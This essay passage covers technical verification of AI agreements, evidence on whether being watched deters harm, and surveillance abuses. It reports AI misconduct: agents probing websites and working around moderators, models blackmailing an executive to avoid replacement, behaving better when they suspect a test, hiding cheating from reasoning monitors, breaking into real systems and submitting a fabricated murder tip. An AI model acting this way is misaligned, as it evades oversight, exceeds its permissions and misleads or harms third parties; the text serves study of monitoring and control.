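Cankaya worries about how governments would respond to mismatches. Dismissing every mismatch as a malfunction would give cheats little to fear, while treating them all as cheating would soon make the agreement collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken American assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. Engineers would have to learn which faults are common before an agreement began. The two sides would also have to settle in advance how much more the owner must reveal after each unexplained mismatch, and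 nobody has yet written a procedure for this.

### Whose computers do the rerun

How much the verifier can learn depends on which computers do the rerun. If the verifier trusts them, it can use them to examine the program and the weights, and be confident about what ran. The owner then has to worry that these computers will leak what they process.

The owner can surround them with shielding and restrict what comes out. Suppose this reduces any possible leak to 1,000 bits a second. A model of a trillion one-byte weights would then take about 250 years to escape:

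8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 250 years

A private message of 10,000 characters, however, would take only 80 seconds, and a description of a valuable new algorithm might not take much longer. The limit therefore hardly protects conversations, though it protects weights very well. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter here, and therefore wants the isolated cluster guarded much more strictly than the rest of the data centre.

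If the owner supplies the computers, its secrets are much safer. The verifier receives only hashes and can confirm that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs, but it can't read the program that connects them. It would have to infer what the program does from measurements such as how much data and computing power each piece of work needed. Training on a trillion tokens requires about a million times as much text as a very long request of a million tokens, so a limit on the size of each piece of work might distinguish training from answering requests. Researchers have not yet settled whether this works.

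Another option is to do the reruns at a neutral site. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a very secure data centre that both sides oversee. The owner's chips would produce commitments during ordinary work, and the owner would later bring the matching data to the site. This would also protect the verifier's secrets, such as the questions in a test about biological weapons.

A neutral site would be easier to guard than an isolated cluster in every data centre. But the data would have to be sent there, which Cankaya's main design avoids. A company might accept sending its data off-site for an ordinary commercial model, but a defence ministry probably wouldn't.

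### Slower links and memory wipes

A verifier that can't easily tell training from inference could also try to make secret training impractical. In a large data centre, the racks of chips have one network for exchanging the results of training and another for prompts and replies. The AI Futures Project proposes unplugging the training network wherever chips are only supposed to run inference, and limiting how much data can pass through the other.

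Ordinary text needs very little capacity. By one rough estimate, a rack could serve its users with a limit of 10 megabytes a second. During normal training, racks repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the model itself. For a trillion-weight model, each update would take more than a day:

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds ≈ 28 hours

This measure reveals no secrets, because a device can limit traffic without reading it. But it would obstruct honest uses that send a lot of data, such as generating video. Researchers are also developing training methods that need far less communication, though there is little evidence about how well those would work for the largest models.

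Memory wipes are meant to deal with this problem by removing any training results a rack has built up. The verifier has the machine fill its memory with random-looking numbers, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. The machine must answer within about a thousandth of a second, which is long enough to look up a number but not to recompute it. If all the answers are right, the numbers must be filling the memory, leaving no room for anything else.

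Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of this method. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the engineers overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory. They then measured how fast a server with NVIDIA H200 chips could produce the numbers, and used the results to estimate that wiping one unit of a newer system, the GB200, would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks.

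The disks are much slower. Amodo's test drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but its speed collapsed after the first 12 gigabytes or so, and filling one terabyte took about 95 minutes. A GB200 unit has 15 terabytes of storage:

15 × 95 minutes ≈ 24 hours

A wipe that takes 24 hours can't happen every day, so Amodo suggests writing to several disks at once, or building data centres in which the disks are separate from the chips. Without disks, a daily wipe would take up about 3% of a chip's working time, which seems tolerable.

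*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a much harder target, a package of limited links, reruns and a wipe every few minutes that governments might install in a hurry. It concludes that no known prototype meets its requirements. Even Amodo's 43 minutes is much too slow for this package. Amodo also had to correct its first results, which left out part of a security requirement, so outsiders should test the method thoroughly before any government relies on it.

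### Training at many sites, and disguised work

Most of these methods are easier to apply when a training run happens in one place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from the University of Oxford and published in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

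Cankaya's scheme is best suited to inference, where the tap can surround a group of a few hundred chips. For training, it would have to surround the whole cluster or record the much faster traffic inside it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, while taps on its internal connections would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the outside taps and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. Either is affordable, but the internal taps could probably record only samples of the traffic.

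One reader asked Cankaya whether the scheme would require a ban on training in several data centres at once, since data leaving one site might go to chips that nobody monitors. The reader suggested monitoring every site in the training run and requiring the hashes of data leaving one site to match those of data arriving at another. This would work only for sites that the developer has declared.

Even at a single site, a company could disguise its work by describing one kind of computation as another. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result, rules out software that can correctly classify every possible program by what it does. The parties would have to limit which programs the chips may run, or accept that the software will sometimes be wrong. Baker and colleagues list better tests for deceptive code and data among the field's unsolved problems.

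A company can also obey a technical rule and still produce a dangerous model. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^25 operations, and better algorithms then triple training efficiency each year. After two years, a run within the limit could produce a model that would originally have needed nine times as many operations. The verifier would still correctly report that the company had kept the rule. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly, and Baker and colleagues stress that somebody must separately work out whether a rule reduces the danger it targets.

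### How soon it could work

Amodo is building a pilot of the rerun method, with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a test at a government-funded research institute, on two servers with 16 H100 chips in total. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the equipment will check where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%.

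The institute will choose how to attack the equipment, without letting Lucid review the plan, and the results will be public even if they are embarrassing. This arrangement is valuable because most designs in the field have not been built. Lucid says the result won't be good enough for a treaty.

The published estimates of readiness look contradictory when set side by side:

| Source | What it concerns | Estimate |
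|---|---|---|
| Harack | Checks on commercial AI with existing enclaves | Possible now; a fuller system needs a few years |
| Harack and colleagues | International rules on computing in data centres | Not verifiable in 2025; verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Projects with thousands of chips, in states determined to cheat | Staff-based layers soonest; no date for the technical ones |
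| Cankaya | Taps and reruns in existing data centres | Deployment should take weeks or months |
| Lucid Computing | A pilot on 16 chips that experts have attacked | 18 months |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months is a requirement for the design, not a forecast of when the research will be finished. The design avoids new kinds of chips in order to meet that requirement. Harack thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets.

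The Oxford estimate of five years is for a full verification system, including special equipment in data centres and a site that rival states both trust. The five years start when governments begin a serious effort, which may be later than the study's publication. Even after that, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited, because few armies would let a rival examine their weapons.

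The engineers' progress reports support the slower estimates. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, cites an assessment in which Amodo divided the rerun approach into 17 pieces of engineering work and rated only four as active. According to Lucid, Amodo considers the security of the rerun computers, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites "not on track", and nobody had begun testing the rerun method against attackers. Lucid also describes the step from two servers to a hundred thousand chips as unsolved. Governments don't yet have a design for Cankaya's equipment that has survived serious attacks, but once they do, they could probably install it within months.

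## Does being watched prevent harm?

Designers of taps, reruns and random checks hope to deter companies and governments from cheating, as well as catch those that do. Brin similarly expects police officers to behave better on camera.

Deterrence depends on a chain of five links. Somebody has to see the act, recognise that it is dangerous, work out who is responsible, and respond in time. Whoever is responsible also has to care about the response. The incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 include a failure at every link:

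| Link | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Seeing the act | Nobody outside noticed the agents probing Hugging Face in May |
| Recognising the danger | A moderator on the German wiki cleaned up the agents' posts as spam |
| Finding who is responsible | RubyGems saw the flood of packages but not whose agents had sent them |
| Responding in time | One OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and the break-in still happened in July |
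| Caring about the response | When moderators deleted the wiki pages, an agent posted a workaround |

### When a threat is large enough

In the simplest model, a threat deters someone if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain

The chance of being caught is itself a product, because each of the first four links has to hold. Suppose a company could make $200 million from a forbidden training run and would lose $1 billion if a regulator caught it. The threat works if the chance of being caught is above 20%. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the overall chance is

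0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

The expected penalty is then $240 million, and the run isn't worth it. But if the chance of tracing the run to the company falls from 70% to 50%, the overall chance falls to 17% and the expected penalty to about $170 million. The run is now worth it, even though the other three links haven't changed.

A better chance of being identified afterwards won't deter someone who intends to die in an attack, because they expect no penalty. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people like this. The problem is milder with a company close to bankruptcy, which can't lose more than it owns.

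Deterrence is also inadequate when harm is irreversible. Suppose 1,000 people could commit fraud and the threat of prison stops 99% of them. Ten go ahead, the courts recover some of the money, and most people would call the policy a success. If the same 1,000 people could each start a pandemic, ten would be far too many. Somebody has to detect preparations for this kind of harm and intervene before the act.

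### Cameras in public places

The largest body of evidence on watching people concerns closed-circuit television (CCTV). Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas (2019) combined 76 studies from four decades. Each study measured crime before and after cameras went up and compared the change with that in an area without them. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), a summary for British police that its publishers updated in 2021, gives the main results. Overall, crime fell by 13% relative to the comparison areas, but the effect varied a lot:

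| Where or how people used the cameras | Change in crime |
|---|---|
| Car parks | Down 37% |
| Residential areas | Down 12% |
| Town and city centres | No significant change |
| With staff actively monitoring the pictures | Down 15% |
| Without active monitoring | No significant change |

Property crime and vehicle crime each fell by 14%, but violent crime did not change significantly. Perhaps thieves plan more than people who get into fights, and so think more about cameras, but the College of Policing notes that the reviews did not test any explanation of how cameras reduce crime. Other measures may also account for some of the reduction. Cameras combined with several other improvements, such as better lighting and fences, cut crime by 34%, while cameras alone, or with just one other measure, had no significant effect.

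The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) still relied on Piza and colleagues four years later. But other reviews disagree about where cameras work. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* lists a 2017 review of only seven studies, all of them randomised or natural experiments, which are better at separating cause from coincidence. That review found that cameras reduced crime by 24% to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations, but not in parking facilities. The estimated reduction in car parks has also shrunk, from 51% in a 2009 review to 37% ten years later. It therefore seems safe to say that cameras can reduce some crime, particularly theft, but not to predict by how much in a new place.

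The difference between monitored and unmonitored cameras matters more for the dispute over AI, because in Brin's open city anyone can look through the cameras but nobody is assigned to monitor them. On this evidence, such cameras might deter much less than he hopes.

### Cameras on police officers

Body-worn cameras are a more direct test of Brin's idea, because they record the people with power. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 2,224 police officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras (1,189 officers) or go without (1,035), then tracked them for at least seven months. The officers largely complied with their assignments, and those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

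The cameras made no detectable difference. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with an uncertainty range from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints from the public, arrests for disorderly conduct and court outcomes didn't change significantly either.

Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations for finding no effect from the cameras. Officers may simply forget they are wearing one. Officers without cameras may also have behaved better around colleagues who wore them, since about a third of calls involved officers from both groups. But in that case use of force across the department should have fallen after the cameras arrived, and it didn't. Bystanders with phones may already have had whatever effect cameras can have, though the researchers also found no effect at night, when fewer other cameras would be recording.

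The trial varied which officers wore cameras but left unchanged how often supervisors watched the footage and what happened afterwards. It therefore tested only the effect of adding cameras, and an officer who expects nobody to watch the footage has little reason to fear it.

Later reviews are only slightly more encouraging. Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of body cameras and found no clear or consistent effect on officers' use of force or arrests, although cameras can reduce complaints, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance adds that cameras may reduce the use of force where officers have less freedom to switch them off. This finding is relevant to any company that runs its own logging. At Anthropic, for example, the setting that disabled the company's bioweapon filters also stopped it from logging flagged messages.

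*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of which concerned body cameras. The use of force fell by 11% and complaints by 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. The two studies in which officers or departments had volunteered found a drop of 31%. If that difference is real, it suggests that monitoring works best on people who already want to behave well, rather than on those a security strategy most needs to deter. But with only two such studies, the gap between volunteers and others could be due to chance.

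### Being caught and being punished

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Real offenders do not seem to follow the simple formula, in which doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught.

Nagin's evidence on severity includes studies of young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over and sentences become harsher. A careful study of criminal records in Florida found almost no drop in offending at 18. A survey found that young men knew about the change, since their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by about five percentage points, but it found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Very long sentences can deter a little. California's "three strikes" law threatened people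 who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one such conviction. Nagin reports that the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

The evidence on the certainty of being caught comes largely from changes in policing. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark, and robberies rose sharply. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, the police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places.

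Nagin distinguishes between police catching offenders after a crime and acting as "sentinels", whose presence persuades people not to commit one. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls didn't help police catch more people, probably because most victims call long after the offender has left. Nagin's view also fits the finding that cameras work better when somebody watches the footage live.

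The evidence suggests that a guard who can visibly stop a forbidden AI activity will deter it more than excellent records will. But when the Danish police disappeared, fraud rose much less than robbery, and a forbidden training run is more like fraud because it happens indoors, takes weeks, and leaves records. The prospect of a later investigation may therefore deter an AI company more than a street robber.

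### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Governments have more to lose than car thieves and more time to weigh the risks, so deterrence might work better on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, relies on deterrence. The aims of its standard agreement with states are to detect in time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material (eight kilograms for plutonium) and to deter states from doing so by the risk of early detection.

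Iraq passed these inspections throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly. The earlier inspectors had checked the buildings Iraq declared and found all the declared material there, but their procedures gave them little chance to look anywhere else, so the first link failed.

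The IAEA did much better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples from the site, and laboratory analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed what looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994, but it collapsed about eight years later, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

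The inspectors saw the violation, understood it and knew North Korea was responsible, but no government was willing to impose a penalty that outweighed the value of a bomb to the regime. A treaty on AI chips could fail in the same way even if every network tap worked perfectly.

Iraq's deception led the IAEA to adopt a stronger model agreement in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. Yet an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The record supports combining inspections with intelligence and whistleblowers, as Baker and colleagues propose for AI. It can't show how many governments were deterred from starting a weapons programme because they expected the IAEA to catch them.

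### The account that OpenAI banned

An AI company is in some ways easier to deter than a government. It has a reputation to protect, shareholders to answer to and assets that a court can seize, and random checks of its chips could make the chance of being caught fairly predictable. Its users are harder to deter because they vary so much. Most people who misuse a chatbot would stop if they thought they would lose their account or hear from the police, but some wouldn't care.

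The attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, was in the second group. According to DW, the 18-year-old killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained what the company had seen. In June 2025, an automated system flagged the account to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the threshold for a referral. According to Astral Codex Ten, about a dozen employees debated the case, and some saw the posts as a sign of possible real violence.

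OpenAI therefore saw the activity and partly recognised the danger, but its response didn't work. According to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the attacker got around the ban with a second account, which the company discovered only after the police had published her name. A ban does little to deter anyone who can open another account, and no penalty is much of a deterrent to someone who is ready to die. Only an intervention could have prevented the attack. It is unknown whether a call to the police would have led to one, since officers would have needed grounds to act and perhaps have had to stay involved for eight months.

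OpenAI has since stopped requiring that a user discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it will consider a referral, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

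A lower threshold would lead companies to report more harmless people. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and in a year one in 100,000 writes something that reviewers find this alarming. If the company refers them all, police forces will receive 5,000 reports, or about 14 a day, and nearly all will concern people who would never have hurt anyone. Armed officers will visit some of those people because of a short story or something they wrote while upset.

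OpenAI had already read the chats in this case, although the case is sometimes taken as an argument for more monitoring. The company needed better judgement about what the chats meant and a response that could reach the person. An outside expert might have judged them differently, which is a reason to have someone independent review the hard cases. That would expose far fewer conversations than opening them all to the authorities.

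### Whether an agent cares

Deterring the company that runs an agent is different from changing what the agent does. A fine gives the company a reason to test its agents, restrict their access and switch them off when something goes wrong. The agent has no money or freedom to lose, and it may finish its task and cease to exist before anyone reads its log.

Monitoring could still affect an agent's behaviour in two ways. The agent might expect a bad consequence and avoid it, as a person would. Or its developer might use records of misconduct to retrain the model, which could correct the behaviour of later agents even if none of them feared punishment.

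The evidence that being watched prevents harm is mixed. When Ozer and colleagues told agents that a human auditor would review their team's chat, the agents were no more likely to report a cheating teammate. Other experiments have found that models behave very differently when they think they are being tested.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a fictional office job in which they could blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% when it concluded that it was a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since whatever made a run seem real might also have made blackmail seem more attractive.

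In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited its written reasoning to remove these remarks, it broke the rules more often. This suggests that some of the improvement came from the model's belief that it was being tested.

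Models are fairly good at spotting tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and scored how well they told the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones may well do better.

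This matters because a test is supposed to predict what a model will do in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

The developer would think the model five times safer than it is.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks everything around it is fake has less reason to hold back. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests after Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recounts that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The mistaken belief does not fully explain the attacks, however. According to Anthropic, when researchers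 edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of causing real harm. Fear of discovery also seems to have had little influence, since the company found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

Most of these experiments concern tests rather than monitoring during real work. If an agent behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching, a developer might prevent a lot of harm by telling it, truthfully, that someone always is. But the agent's good behaviour would then depend on the monitoring, and the developer would learn little about what the agent would do if the monitoring failed. The developer needs to know this because thieves may steal the model, or customers may run it where nobody is watching.

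Retraining a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving can teach it to hide the misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and other researchers at OpenAI had one model read another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. When they used the monitor's verdicts to penalise the monitored model during training, it eventually learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while continuing to cheat, and the monitor missed much of the cheating. Reading the logs is useful, but developers who train against the misbehaviour they find there may lose the ability to detect it.

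### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident with a much less capable model shows that an agent can act while nobody is paying attention. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip about one of them. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, reported that the tip was an invented eyewitness account.

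Claude's false tip did little damage. The police later found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But they learned of it only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date they were told as October 7.

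The tip had been in the police site's records since July, but nobody had recognised it as evidence. It could be marked as spam without anyone knowing that an AI had written it, and the police had no way to trace it to Anthropic. Anthropic has an enormous number of transcripts to search. The Next Web reported that the company scanned 481 million of them to find the four models that had reached the open internet in its cybersecurity tests. Reading that many at one a minute, without sleeping, would take a person 915 years.

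The tip was found after 81 days, too late to deter the agent that sent it, but Anthropic could still warn the police and work on the model's successors. According to Fortune, Anthropic's report on this and other incidents described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

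*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software Anthropic has built to examine a model's actions as it works. If the model aggressively probes a testing environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike deterrence, this doesn't depend on whether the model cares about being caught, which makes it much more promising.

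Preventing harm depends on the software recognising the danger. The Haiku model's task was to use web pages, so a check for unexpected internet access might well have let the false tip through. Software that enforced a rule against submitting forms on outside websites would have caught it. Asking the model to stop might not have been enough, because in a separate case disclosed by Anthropic, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step.

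## How monitoring power has been abused

Anyone trying to detect dangerous AI activity early enough to stop it needs access that other people lack, and people with such access have often misused it. Some employees have spied for personal reasons. Agencies have collected more than the law allowed, police have used systems for purposes other than those they were built for, and governments have used surveillance to suppress their opponents. How each abuse came to light tests Brin's claim that citizens can watch the people who watch them.

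### Employees who spied on their partners

The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) told a US senator that it had confirmed 12 cases since the start of 2003 in which people deliberately misused the National Security Agency's interception systems. Eight involved a spouse or a current or former partner. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair, and used the system to collect that number's calls, recording her husband as a result. One man targeted the phones of nine women over about five years and listened to their conversations.

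Audits of search records exposed four of the cases, and the NSA's compliance office found another. Five emerged through lie-detector tests or because the employees confessed. One came to light because a woman told another government employee she suspected that the man she was sleeping with was listening to her calls. The letter doesn't explain how the employee's agency discovered the remaining case.

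All four audits caught the misuse in the year it happened, and one caught a man four days after he searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses. By contrast, an employee who looked up his girlfriend's calls in 2004 admitted it only in 2011, when he was about to take a lie-detector test.

Twelve cases in a decade is few for such a large agency, but that counts only the people who were caught. If confessions and lie-detector tests expose half of the people the audits miss, about five more escaped notice. Seven of the twelve resigned or retired before anyone could discipline them, and the letter mentions no prosecutions.

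The NSA's software did block one search by the man who looked up his girlfriend's calls. He also tried his own home number, and the software rejected it because the number belonged to an American. His search for his girlfriend, who was a foreigner, went through. A rule built into software can stop an abuse before it happens, but only when the target is someone the rule was written to protect.

### A programme that followed its own rules

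From 2006 the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk, relying on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Some phone companies handed over nearly all their records of who had called whom, when, and for how long, though not what anyone said.

An analyst could search the records only after one of 22 officials agreed that there was reasonable suspicion linking a number to terrorism. The analyst could then see everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with them. If each person has 100 contacts, one approved search can reach

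100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 people

PCLOB (2014), the US government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the NSA's phone records programme. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and a whole country's phone calls cannot all be "relevant" to a single investigation. The board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

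The board had access to classified documents, so its finding is strong evidence that collecting everyone's phone records added little. Other kinds of bulk collection could still be useful, since these records contained no conversations and mostly duplicated what the FBI was already gathering.

The board saw no sign of bad faith and attributed the programme's rule breaches to complexity and scale. The main problem was the programme itself, so an audit like those that caught the NSA employees would have missed it.

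The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. Several overseers already existed. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the programme since May 2006 after hearing only from the government's lawyers, but none wrote an opinion explaining why it was legal until August 2013. Congress had set up the oversight board as an independent agency in 2007, but its chairman took office only five days before the first stories based on the leak (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*).

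### Searches that nobody counted

The FBI has searched Americans' messages under another law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, even with overseers in place. Section 702 lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant. The collection includes many Americans' messages because foreigners also write to Americans.

Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists improper searches of Section 702 data for information about protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Brennan Center wants searches for Americans' information to require a warrant. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the FBI itself has admitted to improper searches for people involved in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol and people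 arrested in the 2020 racial justice protests.

Tighter rules seemed to be working. According to The Record, a news site, searches for Americans fell from 2,964,643 in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023. The number has since risen. A 2024 law requires agents to record their reasons for searching and get approval, and requires the Justice Department to audit the searches. The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 98.9% of the searches the Justice Department reviewed were compliant, and that staff involved in a violation immediately lose their access to the raw data. At that rate, about 630 of the 2023 searches would have been improper.

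But auditors can review only recorded searches. In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that FBI agents had a filtering tool that could pick out Americans' messages. Nobody counted or audited the searches agents made with it, and agents did not record their reasons or get the required approvals. The Brennan Center concludes that the true number of searches for 2024 is probably unknowable.

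The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a more innocent explanation. The tool was a menu that let agents narrow an earlier search to particular people, and officials did not at first regard this as a new search. The Justice Department has since decided that it is one, and the FBI must now record it. This explanation may well be right, but the menu still bypassed every safeguard in the law. A limit on how many questions a verifier may ask about an AI company could fail in the same way if the verifier's software treats a follow-up question as part of the first one.

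In March 2026 the surveillance court issued another opinion. The Brennan Center, citing newspaper reports, says the court found that the FBI was using a similar tool, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA were using such tools too. Senator Ron Wyden told colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses" that affect Americans' rights (Wyden (2026)). He could give details only in a classified letter.

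The public still can't read the opinion. The administration refused a request from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to release it by May 15, then missed a legal deadline in September (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain it. The previous year's opinion also took six months to appear, with parts blacked out (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025).

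Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues because the court had approved another year of it in March (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). Americans cannot read that ruling, and the oversight board, which helped uncover earlier violations, is down to one member.

### From stolen cars to an abortion

Police departments in the United States have installed cameras that photograph passing license plates, largely to find stolen cars and wanted people. One company, Flock Safety, lets departments search each other's cameras. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman and had given her abortion as the reason. The site also found that local police had made thousands of searches related to immigration enforcement.

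The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later reported that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The search for her used cameras that towns had bought to catch car thieves, including towns in states where abortion is legal.

The network already recorded every car, so an officer could use it for a new purpose by typing a different reason, without breaking into anything or building new equipment. The typed reason also exposed the search, because the system logged it and journalists obtained the logs through public records requests. This is close to what Brin has in mind, but it relied on the officer being candid. An officer who had typed "investigation" might have attracted no attention.

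### Informers and their long-term effects

In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers, or roughly one informer for every 87 people in a country of about 16 million. Most East Germans knew that the Stasi existed, but not which of their colleagues, neighbours or relatives reported to it.

Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch measured the lasting damage from Stasi surveillance in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). The Stasi recruited more informers in some districts than in others, partly because its district offices made different decisions. The economists compared places on either side of district borders, which were similar except in how heavily the Stasi had spied on them. Years after reunification, people in the more heavily monitored places trusted each other and public institutions less, earned less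 and were more likely to be unemployed.

Comparing neighbouring areas makes it less likely that differences in wealth or rebelliousness explain the result, though the district offices may have differed in other ways. The study also can't separate the effects of being watched from the effects of how the Stasi used the information, such as to end people's careers. A government considering surveillance may find the two hard to separate as well.

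Surveillance can also make people censor themselves even when nobody punishes them. Medine expected the phone records programme to have this effect on journalists' sources and on advocacy groups, but he did not measure it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for the effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016) by counting visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Visits fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, and the trend, which had been upward, turned downward.

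Penney had only total page views, so he could not tell who stopped reading or why. Some people may have lost interest in terrorism or got their information elsewhere. The timing fits self-censorship, but a study of 48 articles can't establish how common it was. The NSA had been collecting data for years before the drop, so if fear caused it, people became afraid when they found out about the collection. This is a difficulty for reciprocal transparency, because telling people what a government can see allows them to object but may also make them more careful about what they read.

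### Who found out

The cases came to light in very different ways:

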